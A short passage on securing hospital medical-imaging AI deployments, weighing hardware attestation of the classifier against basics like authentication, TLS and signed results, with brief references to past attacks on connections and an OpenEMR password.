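For most hospitals, work on attestation or proofs would be premature until authentication, TLS and signed results are working. Pestilence needed only an unprotected connection, and the tester who changed the ECG in OpenEMR started with a guessable password. Neither attack touched a model, so running the model in protected hardware would not have made either one harder. If an archive accepts findings from any machine and the viewer displays unsigned ones, an attacker can bypass the attested server and send a false result directly.

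The argument against attestation is weaker when another organization runs the classifier. A hospital that sends its X-rays to a manufacturer's cloud can secure all its own accounts and connections and still not know what software the manufacturer is running. Attestation lets the hospital check. The manufacturer also does most of the work, so attestation need not take hospital staff away from fixing passwords and certificates.

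Protected hardware is hard to add later. A hospital buying an AI server can ask for a processor that supports attestation and a published hash of the approved package, even if it won't start checking attestation reports until its archive and viewers are ready.
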